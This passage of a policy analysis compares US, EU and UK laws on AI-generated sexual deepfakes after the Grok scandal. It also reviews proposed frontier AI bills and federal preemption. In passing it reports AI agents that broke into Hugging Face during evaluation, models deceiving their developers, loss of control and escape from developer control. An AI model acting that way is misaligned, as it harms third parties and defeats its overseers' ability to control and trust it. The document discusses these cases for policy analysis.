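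A platform must take the image down within 48 hours of a valid request and try to remove known identical copies, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 47, §223a*. It is not liable if it removes something in good faith that turns out to be lawful. The Federal Trade Commission can penalize a platform that ignores the rules, including a nonprofit.

This procedure works better for a single leaked photograph than for images made with a generator. The victim, or someone acting for her, first has to find the picture. Platforms only have to look for identical copies, and a user of an editing tool can make ten slightly different versions in a few minutes. The removal duty also came too late for the victims of January 2026, because platforms had a year to prepare, until May 19, 2026 (National Law Review, 2026).

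### California's AB 621 and the letter to xAI

AB 621 took effect on January 1, 2026, the same day as SB 53. According to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025), people shown in sexual deepfakes could already sue anyone who created and intentionally disclosed the material and knew or should have known that they had not consented. The new law adds liability for people who help. Daily Journal's *Assembly Bill 621 strengthening protections against deepfake pornography* calls this perhaps the law's most significant change, because facilitators had long avoided liability by claiming ignorance or a lack of control.

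A company that receives evidence that it is supplying a "deepfake pornography service" has 30 days to take all necessary steps to stop providing the services that keep the site running. LegiList's *AB 621* lists maximum statutory damages of $50,000, or $250,000 if the violation was malicious. Certain public attorneys can also sue, which helps victims who can't afford a lawyer or don't want their names in a court file.

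The most obvious suppliers are web hosts and payment companies, but a model developer could also be one. If an undressing site sends photographs its users upload to a commercial AI model, the company selling access to that model helps keep the site running, whatever the model's size. The rule works less well against a developer that published its model's weights, because the site already has a copy and the developer has no service to cut off.

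The Daily Journal predicts that the law will make platforms reconsider business models that profit from such images. That may be optimistic, because the bill does not apply to conduct protected by federal law, according to the California Legislature's analysis, and Section 230, a federal statute, generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Internet service providers are also exempt when they only carry the traffic. A company whose own model generates the image has a weaker claim to Section 230's protection than one that only hosts it.

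On January 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing non-consensual sexual images and CSAM, and gave it five days to show what it was doing about them. He relied on the section of the Civil Code that AB 621 had just amended, criminal laws about sexual images, and the Unfair Competition Law. He did not rely on SB 53, although it was in force and was written for companies like xAI. A week later, a bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general demanded further action from xAI in a joint letter, according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *AG Kaul, Bipartisan Coalition of AGs Demand Action from xAI* (2026).

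AB 621 applies more clearly to xAI's own conduct than to its suppliers'. The 30-day rule would probably not require anyone to cut Grok off, because "deepfake pornography service" describes a dedicated site much better than a general chatbot. But Grok both made the pictures and posted them, and after so much press coverage, xAI could hardly claim by the second week of January that it had no reason to know the people in them had not consented.

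### The DEFIANCE Act

Congress has not yet given victims of sexual deepfakes a matching nationwide right to sue. The DEFIANCE Act would let them seek damages from the individuals who created the images, as Feiner (2026) reported for The Verge. The Senate passed it without objection on January 13, 2026, during the Grok scandal. In mid-June, the House was still holding the bill "at the desk", having neither sent it to a committee nor voted on it, according to wtfvote.us' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*. Unless the House passes it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

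Even if it passes, victims will have to identify whoever made the image, and that person may be anonymous and unable to pay damages. In California, AB 621 addresses this by giving victims someone else to sue, unless federal law preempts it.

### The Digital Services Act and the investigation of X

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires every online platform to remove illegal content once the platform knows about it. Only platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which the DSA defines separately from the AI Act.

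Seck and Maier stress that a very large platform must make a separate assessment before it introduces a feature that could seriously affect these risks, and can't wait for the yearly report. The image editing X introduced in December 2025 was such a feature. Given what followed, they consider it "more than likely" that X made no good-faith assessment. The inference is reasonable, but a company can also assess a risk honestly and get it wrong. The Commission can demand X's documents, which would settle whether X made such an assessment.

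By early December, the investigation that the Commission opened on January 26, 2026 had led to no publicly known penalty over Grok. On December 3, Vergnolle still treated the investigation as a test of whether the EU can enforce its existing rules. In her view, if regulators can't act effectively in a case involving sexual images of children, they have little hope of doing so with more contested content.

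The Commission opened a case against Meta in April 2024 and announced preliminary findings on December 3, 2026, more than two and a half years later. Meta can still reply before any decision, and the fine could reach 6% of its worldwide turnover. If the investigation of Grok takes as long, it would reach preliminary findings in the second half of 2028.

The Meta case also suggests how detailed an assessment has to be. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) faults the company for not examining specific tactics used in scam advertisements, such as AI-generated endorsements by public figures. By that standard, X could not satisfy the DSA just by stating that people might abuse an image editor. It would have to consider the obvious ways of doing so, including prompting the editor in a public reply to a stranger's photograph.

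The DSA applies to X as a platform but not to the developer of an undressing app that works outside any platform. Lawmakers wrote the AI Act ban largely to cover such developers.

### The EU ban on nudification tools

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added two prohibited practices to Article 5 of the AI Act, both in effect since December 2, 2026. One concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. The other concerns CSAM and does not require an identifiable real child, so wholly synthetic material can count.

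A ban on every system *able* to make such pictures would cover most image generators, so the text limits it. Offering a system on the EU market is illegal in either of these situations:

- Making the material is the system's intended purpose.
- Making it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" it and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

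The intended-purpose rule covers an app that advertises that it can undress women in photographs, while a general chatbot's compliance depends on its safeguards. One unusual output that nobody can reproduce is not enough for a violation, and neither is an output that a user gets only after substantially altering the system.

The recitals list possible safeguards: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse, and responding to complaints. The European Union treats these measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. This wording is weaker than "reliably prevent" in the article, and companies and regulators will probably argue over the difference. Seck and Maier pointed out in March that no technical safeguard is perfect, so the law has to tolerate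 some failures if general image generators are to remain legal.

Grok would have had trouble passing this test in early January, when simple requests worked. It is less clear whether it would have passed after the later restrictions, because many of the sexualized pictures it still made showed revealing outfits and would not count. Refusals by other companies' chatbots are useful evidence of what the state of the art allows.

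### Whether the ban covers a general-purpose model

The ban applies to AI systems, while the AI Act's duties on systemic risk apply to models. A system is roughly the finished product, such as a chatbot, app or website with a model inside. A company that offers its own chatbot is the provider of a system, so the ban applies to Grok, ChatGPT and their competitors whether or not the underlying model poses systemic risk. It also applies to a small company that builds an image app on someone else's model.

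It is harder to say whether the ban covers a developer that only publishes model weights. In the Swedish commentary *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, Alexandersson (2026) notes that the Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not protect prohibited systems. Someone who modifies an open model and supplies a finished undressing tool may therefore break the law, but he considers it far from obvious that distributing the weights alone would do so. The recitals mention "open-source releases" when they discuss which corrective measures are reasonable, which suggests that lawmakers did not mean to exclude open releases altogether.

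Much will depend on what "significant technical modification" means. Retraining a model on thousands of nude photographs would surely qualify. Downloading an add-on someone else trained takes a minute and no skill, so a regulator could argue that the modification is insignificant and that the original provider should have expected it. The provider would answer that the add-on is another person's work.

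The recitals also state that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images. A provider may lawfully develop a model that could produce such images, and its duty starts when it puts a system on the market or into service.

### What the ban leaves out

The recitals define intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. They expressly exclude realistic, partially nude pictures that reveal none of these and show no sexual activity. The ban therefore does not cover a fake picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini, like many of those Grok made. Seck and Maier warned of this gap while the bill was under negotiation. The TAKE IT DOWN Act and AB 621 have much the same gap, because they also concern nudity and sexual conduct.

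The rule on manipulation could create another loophole. Changing an existing intimate image does not count as manipulation if the change neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor alters the nature of the sexual activity. Lawmakers had harmless edits in mind, such as a new background or more contrast. But the maker of a face-swapping tool could argue that putting a woman's face on a performer in an existing pornographic video does neither. The better answer is that the tool generates new material showing a different person, who never consented, and the exception applies only to manipulation.

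The ban probably doesn't make it illegal for private individuals to use AI tools in this way, although Alexandersson writes that it does. The new text prohibits use only by a "deployer", and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. The ban covers a man who sells fake nudes, but probably not a teenager who makes one of a classmate, although national criminal law may apply to the teenager.

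Tools that make sexual images with the consent of the person shown remain legal, but the recitals call for reliable ways to collect and prove that consent. Seck and Maier worry that such checks create privacy risks, particularly for sex workers, who may have good reasons not to give an app their identity documents.

### Enforcing the ban

National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement. The AI Office has sole responsibility, with some exceptions, when the same corporate group develops both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, as with Grok. National authorities are responsible for independent apps built on another company's model.

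The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that the higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. Many undressing apps are run by small businesses. A business with a turnover of €500,000 would face a fine of at most €35,000, which it might treat as a cost of doing business unless the authorities also take its app off the market.

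Regulators may have more trouble locating these businesses than fining them. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU as the ban came into force. It is too early to call that a failure, but it explains why the Commission used the DSA on the first day to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading through their services. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* also announces draft guidelines on the ban, open for comment until January 8, 2027.

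### The United Kingdom

England and Wales go further than the EU or US federal law in punishing the user. Since February 2026, it has been an offense to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to request one, so a person can break the law without publishing anything. English law also treats someone wearing only underwear as being in an intimate state, though whether a bikini counts is more debatable. The law therefore covers some pictures that the EU ban leaves out.

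In January 2026, the UK government said it would use its Crime and Policing Bill to criminalize supplying tools designed for nudification. A test based on design suits dedicated apps, but it is narrower than the EU's test, which also covers a general chatbot with poor safeguards.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on January 12, two weeks before the European Commission did. Ofcom is examining whether X assessed the risks before changing its service and whether it removed illegal images quickly enough. The Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. But Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because of how the act treats chatbots.

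### What a developer must do before release

These laws offer victims much more than transparency laws do. A victim can have a picture removed within two days, sue for damages in California, or complain to a European regulator, none of which SB 53 entitles her to do.

Most of the direct laws, however, impose no duties on a company that is about to release a new image model. The TAKE IT DOWN Act applies once someone publishes a picture. AB 621's 30-day rule begins when a supplier receives evidence about a site that already exists. The DSA and the Online Safety Act require platforms to assess their own services in advance, so a developer that sells its model to platforms has no such duty.

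The AI Act ban comes closest to requiring testing before release. A provider breaks the law by marketing a system without adequate safeguards, even if nobody has misused it yet, and it can't know whether its safeguards work unless it tries to defeat them. But a tester who gets a system to generate CSAM has produced illegal material. The Act's recitals give red-teaming (testing by deliberate attack) as an example of legitimate activity, but only where national law provides a defense.

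The ban doesn't require the provider to publish those tests, though. Seck and Maier had wanted companies to explain how their safeguards work, in enough detail for independent technologists to check the claims, but the final text doesn't require this. A regulator therefore has to ask for the information, and the public may learn of a weak filter only after people have found a way around it. Frontier transparency laws are meant to make companies publish such assessments, but the state laws don't cover this harm, and the EU's process lets a provider decide that it isn't systemic.

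Laws that regulate synthetic sexual imagery directly also have to name the harm in advance. The EU's ban took effect eleven months after the Grok scandal. If a model makes it possible to humiliate people in a new way, the ban will not cover that until lawmakers amend it. A general duty to look for serious risks before release could cover the new harm from the start, if the law defined risk broadly enough.

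## The case for narrow and for broad coverage, and the bills that would change it

California, New York and Illinois make frontier developers plan for a few disastrous harms, while the EU makes them consider a much longer list. Both approaches have thoughtful supporters, but many people who argue about these laws care mainly about other questions, such as whether states should regulate AI development at all, or whether publishing a plan achieves anything.

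### The case for a short list

Courts deal with most harm after it happens. They can order a thief to repay the money or a careless company to compensate the person it injured. Compensation doesn't work for a pandemic, because it can't help the dead and no company could afford to pay everyone else. A legislature that wants to protect people from such a disaster has to act beforehand, and requiring developers to plan for it is one of the milder options.

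The worst harms may also depend on the most advanced models. If only a handful of models can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, the companies that train them are best placed to prevent it. But hundreds of models can write a scam email, so a duty on a few large companies would leave scammers with many other models to use. The chairs of the EU's Code of Practice used similar reasoning when they urged the Commission to limit providers' duties to risks specific to the frontier.

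Other laws already cover much ordinary misuse. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, would let experiments with technology proceed unless there is a concrete, near-term threat, and would leave specific abuses to targeted laws (*The high price of regulating AI*, R Street Institute). *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (Howell, 2026) argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI is as important as managing those of frontier models, and that developers can't manage the risks alone and shouldn't have to. Perault and Ramaswamy want Congress to govern the national AI market and states to police harmful uses within their borders (*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, 2025, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz).

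These writers give reasons to keep ordinary misuse out of frontier laws, but they don't necessarily support a law about catastrophes either. Under Thierer's test, lawmakers should arguably act on fraud and fake nudes first, since both are more concrete today than an AI-assisted pandemic.

A longer list of harms also takes more time to assess. A company that has to assess 30 harms may assess all of them badly, because people who could be testing its biology safeguards have to write a few paragraphs about everything else. The R Street page criticizes "omni-purpose frameworks and broad compliance duties" in state AI laws. Supporters of a longer list can reply that the EU's Code requires a full assessment only of the risks a company finds systemic, although this also lets the company decide which harms to drop.

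### The First Amendment limit

A longer list could also violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. The most relevant case is *X Corp. v. Bonta*. California's AB 587 required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism, disinformation and harassment. X sued, and in September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that these reporting rules probably violated the Constitution.

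California had relied on a lenient test that lets governments require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their products. The judges thought the reports went further, because a company has to take a position on a political controversy to explain what it counts as hate speech or disinformation. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, a test that few laws pass. California later settled the case and agreed not to enforce the rules.

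The decision is a smaller threat to a law about pathogens, because whether a model can help a beginner culture a virus is mostly a factual question. A developer could still object that a framework also makes it state opinions about which risks are acceptable. The threat would grow if California added disinformation or harassment to SB 53, because a developer could argue that the state was again making a company define contested kinds of speech. Requiring only numbers might not solve the problem, since the blocked rules also required statistics on how often companies acted against each category.

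Sexual images would be easier to add. The First Amendment doesn't protect CSAM made with real children, and deciding whether a picture shows a real person naked is much less controversial than deciding whether a post is extremist. Still, *X Corp.* concerned a platform's rules for other people's posts, and the court ruled early in the case, so the decision doesn't settle how judges would treat a report about a developer's own model.

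### The case for a longer list

The state laws leave out harms that already have victims, such as the millions of sexualized pictures people made with Grok, while the AI-assisted pandemic they cover is still a forecast. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* mocks the California and New York laws as focused on a "semi-sentient" model that evades control. That is unfair to SB 53's weapons clause, which covers human misuse, but it reflects a common suspicion that legislators chose exotic dangers over familiar ones.

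Developers also have evidence that nobody else has. A victim may see only one fake picture, but the company can count how many users asked for such pictures and how many requests got past the filter, and check whether the latest update made things worse. Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 as a source of evidence about severe risks, but their argument applies at least as well to common misuse, which produces far more data.

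Thresholds based on deaths and monetary damage exclude injuries to dignity, however many people suffer them. The civil society groups that protested against the EU's draft Code had a similar concern about fundamental rights. In Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also calls for protection from "the full spectrum of risks", including technology that will "hurt our kids".

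A fraud ring that steals small sums from 40,000 people can do as much financial damage as one huge theft from a cryptocurrency exchange, and it probably causes more hardship.

Someone who prefers a short list of harms can accept all of this and still think a frontier law is the wrong remedy, because many undressing apps come from small businesses that such a law would never cover. Supporters of a longer list can answer that the largest known flood of these images came from a large AI company.

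### Do these harms depend on frontier models?

The evidence varies with the harm. Sexual images depend on frontier models the least, since undressing apps are years older than Grok's image editor.

For biological weapons, there is more reason to focus on the best models. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that several companies said in 2025 that their frontier models posed updated risks of enabling biological threats. It also quotes Newsom's expert group, which found that evidence of models helping novices with such weapons had grown within a few months.

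Cyberattacks are in between. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's most advanced models, but many of the attackers behind the rise in attacks in autumn 2026 used cheap open models.

Even if a harm depends on frontier models, it is hard to say which models count. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put only three models (GPT-4.5 and two versions of Grok) above the states' threshold of 10^26 operations, and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The estimates probably undercount the models above the threshold, because Anthropic has published a framework to comply with SB 53 and none of its models was among the three. They still suggest that the threshold might leave out many capable models.

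### Is existing law enough?

Within about two weeks of the surge in sexualized images, Bonta was able to demand under existing law that xAI stop. But by then Grok had made most of the pictures in the January estimates. Removal orders and lawsuits come after the harm, and they work badly when thousands of people have copies.

Fraud has been illegal for centuries, so a new prohibition would add little. Fraudsters are hard to find, however, and may be in another country. A developer can at least close a fraudster's account, and it may see the same script going out to thousands of people before any victim complains. A law requiring developers to disclose how they look for such patterns would add something that criminal law lacks.

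That duty doesn't necessarily belong in a frontier law. A separate fraud law could cover every company that sells access to a capable model, without the audits and capability thresholds that make sense for bioweapons. The case for using existing frontier laws is mostly practical, since the reporting channels and state offices already exist.

### Does disclosure change what developers do?

A longer list of covered harms would achieve little if companies published their plans and carried on as before. CSIS cites two scorecards that give reason to worry about this. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. The Midas Project graded companies on the safety promises they made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Anthropic got a B–, and the other leading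 developers got a C or worse.

Both scorecards mostly concern voluntary promises. They show that companies often do less than they promise when there is no penalty, which is one reason to make the promises binding. They can't show whether binding promises work, and SB 53 is too new for a good comparison of companies' conduct before and after it took effect.

Critics of SB 53 think its weaknesses are already clear. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law doesn't require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model people are using. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* concludes that the act "merely provides disclosure of intentions" and rates it no higher than "partial" on any of ten principles. Some of these ratings are harsh, since the principles include explainability and training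 data, which SB 53 was never meant to regulate.

Some of the law's supporters agree that disclosure is too weak by itself. In a report for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey values it for holding developers to their safety commitments but calls it a starting point. Newsom said SB 53 "does a little, not enough". Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports the state transparency laws but argues that AI is advancing too fast for transparency alone to be enough.

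These complaints are about how much the laws demand. Most of the recent proposals would make the laws stricter without covering any more kinds of harm.

### OpenAI's request to amend SB 53

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a month after disclosing that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. The company had lobbied against the bill the year before (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

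OpenAI wants developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. According to Constantin, OpenAI would count only conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information as a serious incident. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

The amendment would extend SB 53 to break-ins that injure nobody and cost far less than $1 billion, which the law mostly doesn't cover now. The Hugging Face hack fits the amendment closely. The amendment would do almost nothing about misuse by the public, because it applies to models still in training or evaluation, which users normally can't access. It would not cover a criminal who used a released model for the same break-in.

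The proposal could also affect competition. OpenAI said its own stricter safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, an executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, doubted that competitors could absorb such costs as easily as OpenAI. Even if he is right, the safeguards may still be worth having. California could address the problem by exempting smaller developers, as SB 53 already does for its main duties.

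### California's AB 1 and SB 27

On December 7, 2026, the first day of California's new legislative session, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would rewrite SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, summarizes the main changes:

- The state would place evaluators inside large developers.
- The computing threshold for a frontier model would fall to 10^25 operations, the same figure the EU uses.
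- Recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the research that produces better AI, would become a catastrophic risk.

Newsweek adds that developers would have to assess and address severe threats before using a model internally or releasing it. The Office of Emergency Services could order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release.

AB 1 would add recursive self-improvement to the harms covered. That risk begins inside the company and exists even if no user does anything wrong, though it could later make a model more dangerous in a criminal's hands. The bill's lower threshold matters more for misuse, because it would bring in models that the present law does not cover. Suppose Grok's image generator took 3 × 10^25 operations to train. AB 1 would make it a frontier model, and xAI would have to list its restrictions on use in a transparency report if that duty stays as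 it is. The sexual images would still not count as a catastrophic risk.

SB 27, State Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is mainly about the speed of AI research. It would require developers to report monthly how they divide their computing power among risk mitigation, research and serving customers. The Office of Emergency Services could cap the share used for frontier research, require a minimum share for safety, and delay the internal use of models that automate AI research. Mowshowitz supports both bills but calls SB 27 much more aggressive, and says he would not have endorsed it a year earlier.

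As Newsweek and Mowshowitz describe them, neither bill would make developers assess ordinary fraud, harassment or sexual images. Bonta is a sponsor of both, but together they would not cover the full spectrum of risks he mentioned. He may expect other laws to cover the rest.

### The federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), large developers would have to publish frameworks much like those the states require. They would also have to hire licensed auditors to judge every six months whether the framework was adequate. The Illinois Act does not require its auditors to make that judgment.

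Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the federal draft's definitions with those in state laws. The draft drops the requirement that a catastrophic risk involve a single incident. A critical safety incident would no longer have to cause actual harm, so a developer might have to report stolen weights even if nobody was hurt. But the draft leaves out incidents in which a model deceives its developer.

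Without the single-incident rule, the fraud ring's losses could be added together. The ring would probably still fall outside the definition, because people direct it and the draft otherwise largely follows the state laws. An unsupervised agent that stole from the same 40,000 victims over a year could now qualify.

The draft also sets penalties for using AI to help commit certain financial crimes or to impersonate a federal official. These penalties apply to the user and don't add to the harms the developer must assess.

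Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. Obernolte's office describes it as part of the same broader framework (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to a summary from Trahan's office, the bill restores deception to the list of reportable incidents and includes loss of control without requiring an injury (*FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026), so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack. A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which could answer the complaint that developers choose their own standards. The bill is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

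Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, exceeded California's thresholds for casualties or damage, and came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. California's list is longer, adding chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and four crimes that a model might commit unsupervised. But California's list determines what a developer has to plan for and disclose, while Anthropic's determines when the government can stop a model.

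Safety advocates criticized Anthropic's bill mostly for making it hard to block models. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would weigh the harm that a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports an objection from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that the bill doesn't require the court to consider the harm of *not* blocking the model. Hashim also criticizes the bill for not letting the department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, but praises its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

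| Proposal | What it would add | What it would remove or leave out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's request | Break-ins by models in training or evaluation | The same break-ins by users of released models |
| AB 1 | Recursive self-improvement; models above 10^25 operations | Ordinary fraud and sexual images |
| SB 27 | Reports and limits on computing power for AI research | Ordinary fraud and sexual images |
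| Great American AI Act draft | Harm that builds up over several incidents; some incidents without injury | Deception of the developer as a reportable incident; most state frontier rules, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | Loss of control without injury; minimum requirements for frameworks | State frontier laws |
| Anthropic's bill | A federal power to block models in narrow cases | State frontier laws, and states' power to suspend models over catastrophic risk |

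### How preemption sorts state laws

Federal preemption means an act of Congress displaces state law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The newer proposals are narrower and sort laws in two different ways.

The Great American AI Act draft would restrict state AI laws mainly according to the stage they regulate. For three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. They could still enforce generally applicable laws and laws about what happens after release, including how companies offer AI products and how people use them. Roll Call reports that, according to a document from Trahan's office, the draft would preempt AB 2013, California's law on summaries of training data, and "federalize" the three states' frontier laws, while leaving state attorneys general the power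 to enforce the new federal standards.

Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's bill would preempt some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone. Hashim says the FRONTIER Act handles preemption in much the same way. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic argued that preemption should be "surgical" and leave issues such as child safety and consumer protection to the states. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the bill's wording on this was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

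The table gives the likely results for several kinds of state law, including one that no state has passed.

| State law | Great American AI Act draft | Anthropic's bill |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois Act | Preempts | Preempts |
| A crime of sharing sexual deepfakes | Leaves in place | Leaves in place |
| AB 621's liability for people who help deepfake pornography sites | Leaves in place | Probably leaves in place |
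| A child-safety law about how companies offer chatbots | Leaves in place | Leaves in place |
| A child-safety law that dictates how companies train a model | May preempt | Probably leaves in place |
| A duty on frontier developers to publish their tests for sexual images of adults | May preempt | Probably preempts |

Most state laws on deepfakes would therefore survive, because they govern what people do with images after a model has made them. Representative Erin Houchin, who supports the draft Great American AI Act, says it preserves states' ability to protect children (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). That is largely true of laws about use, but the Future of Privacy Forum warns that the line between development and deployment becomes harder to draw when a law requires changes to how a company trains, tests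 or designs a model before release. Some of the most effective safeguards against sexual images, such as removing abusive pictures from the training data, are applied during development.

An exception for child safety also doesn't cover laws that protect adults. Under a clause like Anthropic's, a state might still be able to make developers disclose how they prevent CSAM, but not how they prevent fake nudes of adult women, unless the law qualified under another exception.

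Preemption would leave ordinary misuse mostly to the states while barring them from adding it to frontier transparency laws. Only Congress could then expand the list of covered harms. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft turns the current floor for state AI laws into "a federal ceiling". This is a serious problem for anyone who wants broader coverage, because states have amended their AI laws much faster than Congress has passed any.

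The case for one national rule is strongest when a law requires changes to the model itself. Kevin Frazier argues in the Yale Journal on Regulation that developers can't afford 50 separate training runs to satisfy 50 states, so one state's demands would shape the model everyone else gets. Publishing a document costs far less, and a company can send nearly the same one to every state, so Frazier's argument applies better to laws that mandate training methods than to SB 53. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues more broadly in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing.

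OpenAI has offered its own federal proposal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes it for specifying preemption in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors the system would depend on. If Congress enacted the proposal in that form, states could lose their rules long before the federal replacement was ready. Anthropic says Congress should not preempt state law without a federal law at least as strong as the framework Anthropic proposes.

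The new Congress begins on January 3, 2027. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, says that its members want heavier regulation but that any bill must survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, although the midterm results could bring a federal standard. Newsweek notes that if California passes AB 1 or SB 27 and Congress then adopts the Great American AI Act draft as written, some of the state's new rules on testing and controlling AI development could conflict with federal law.
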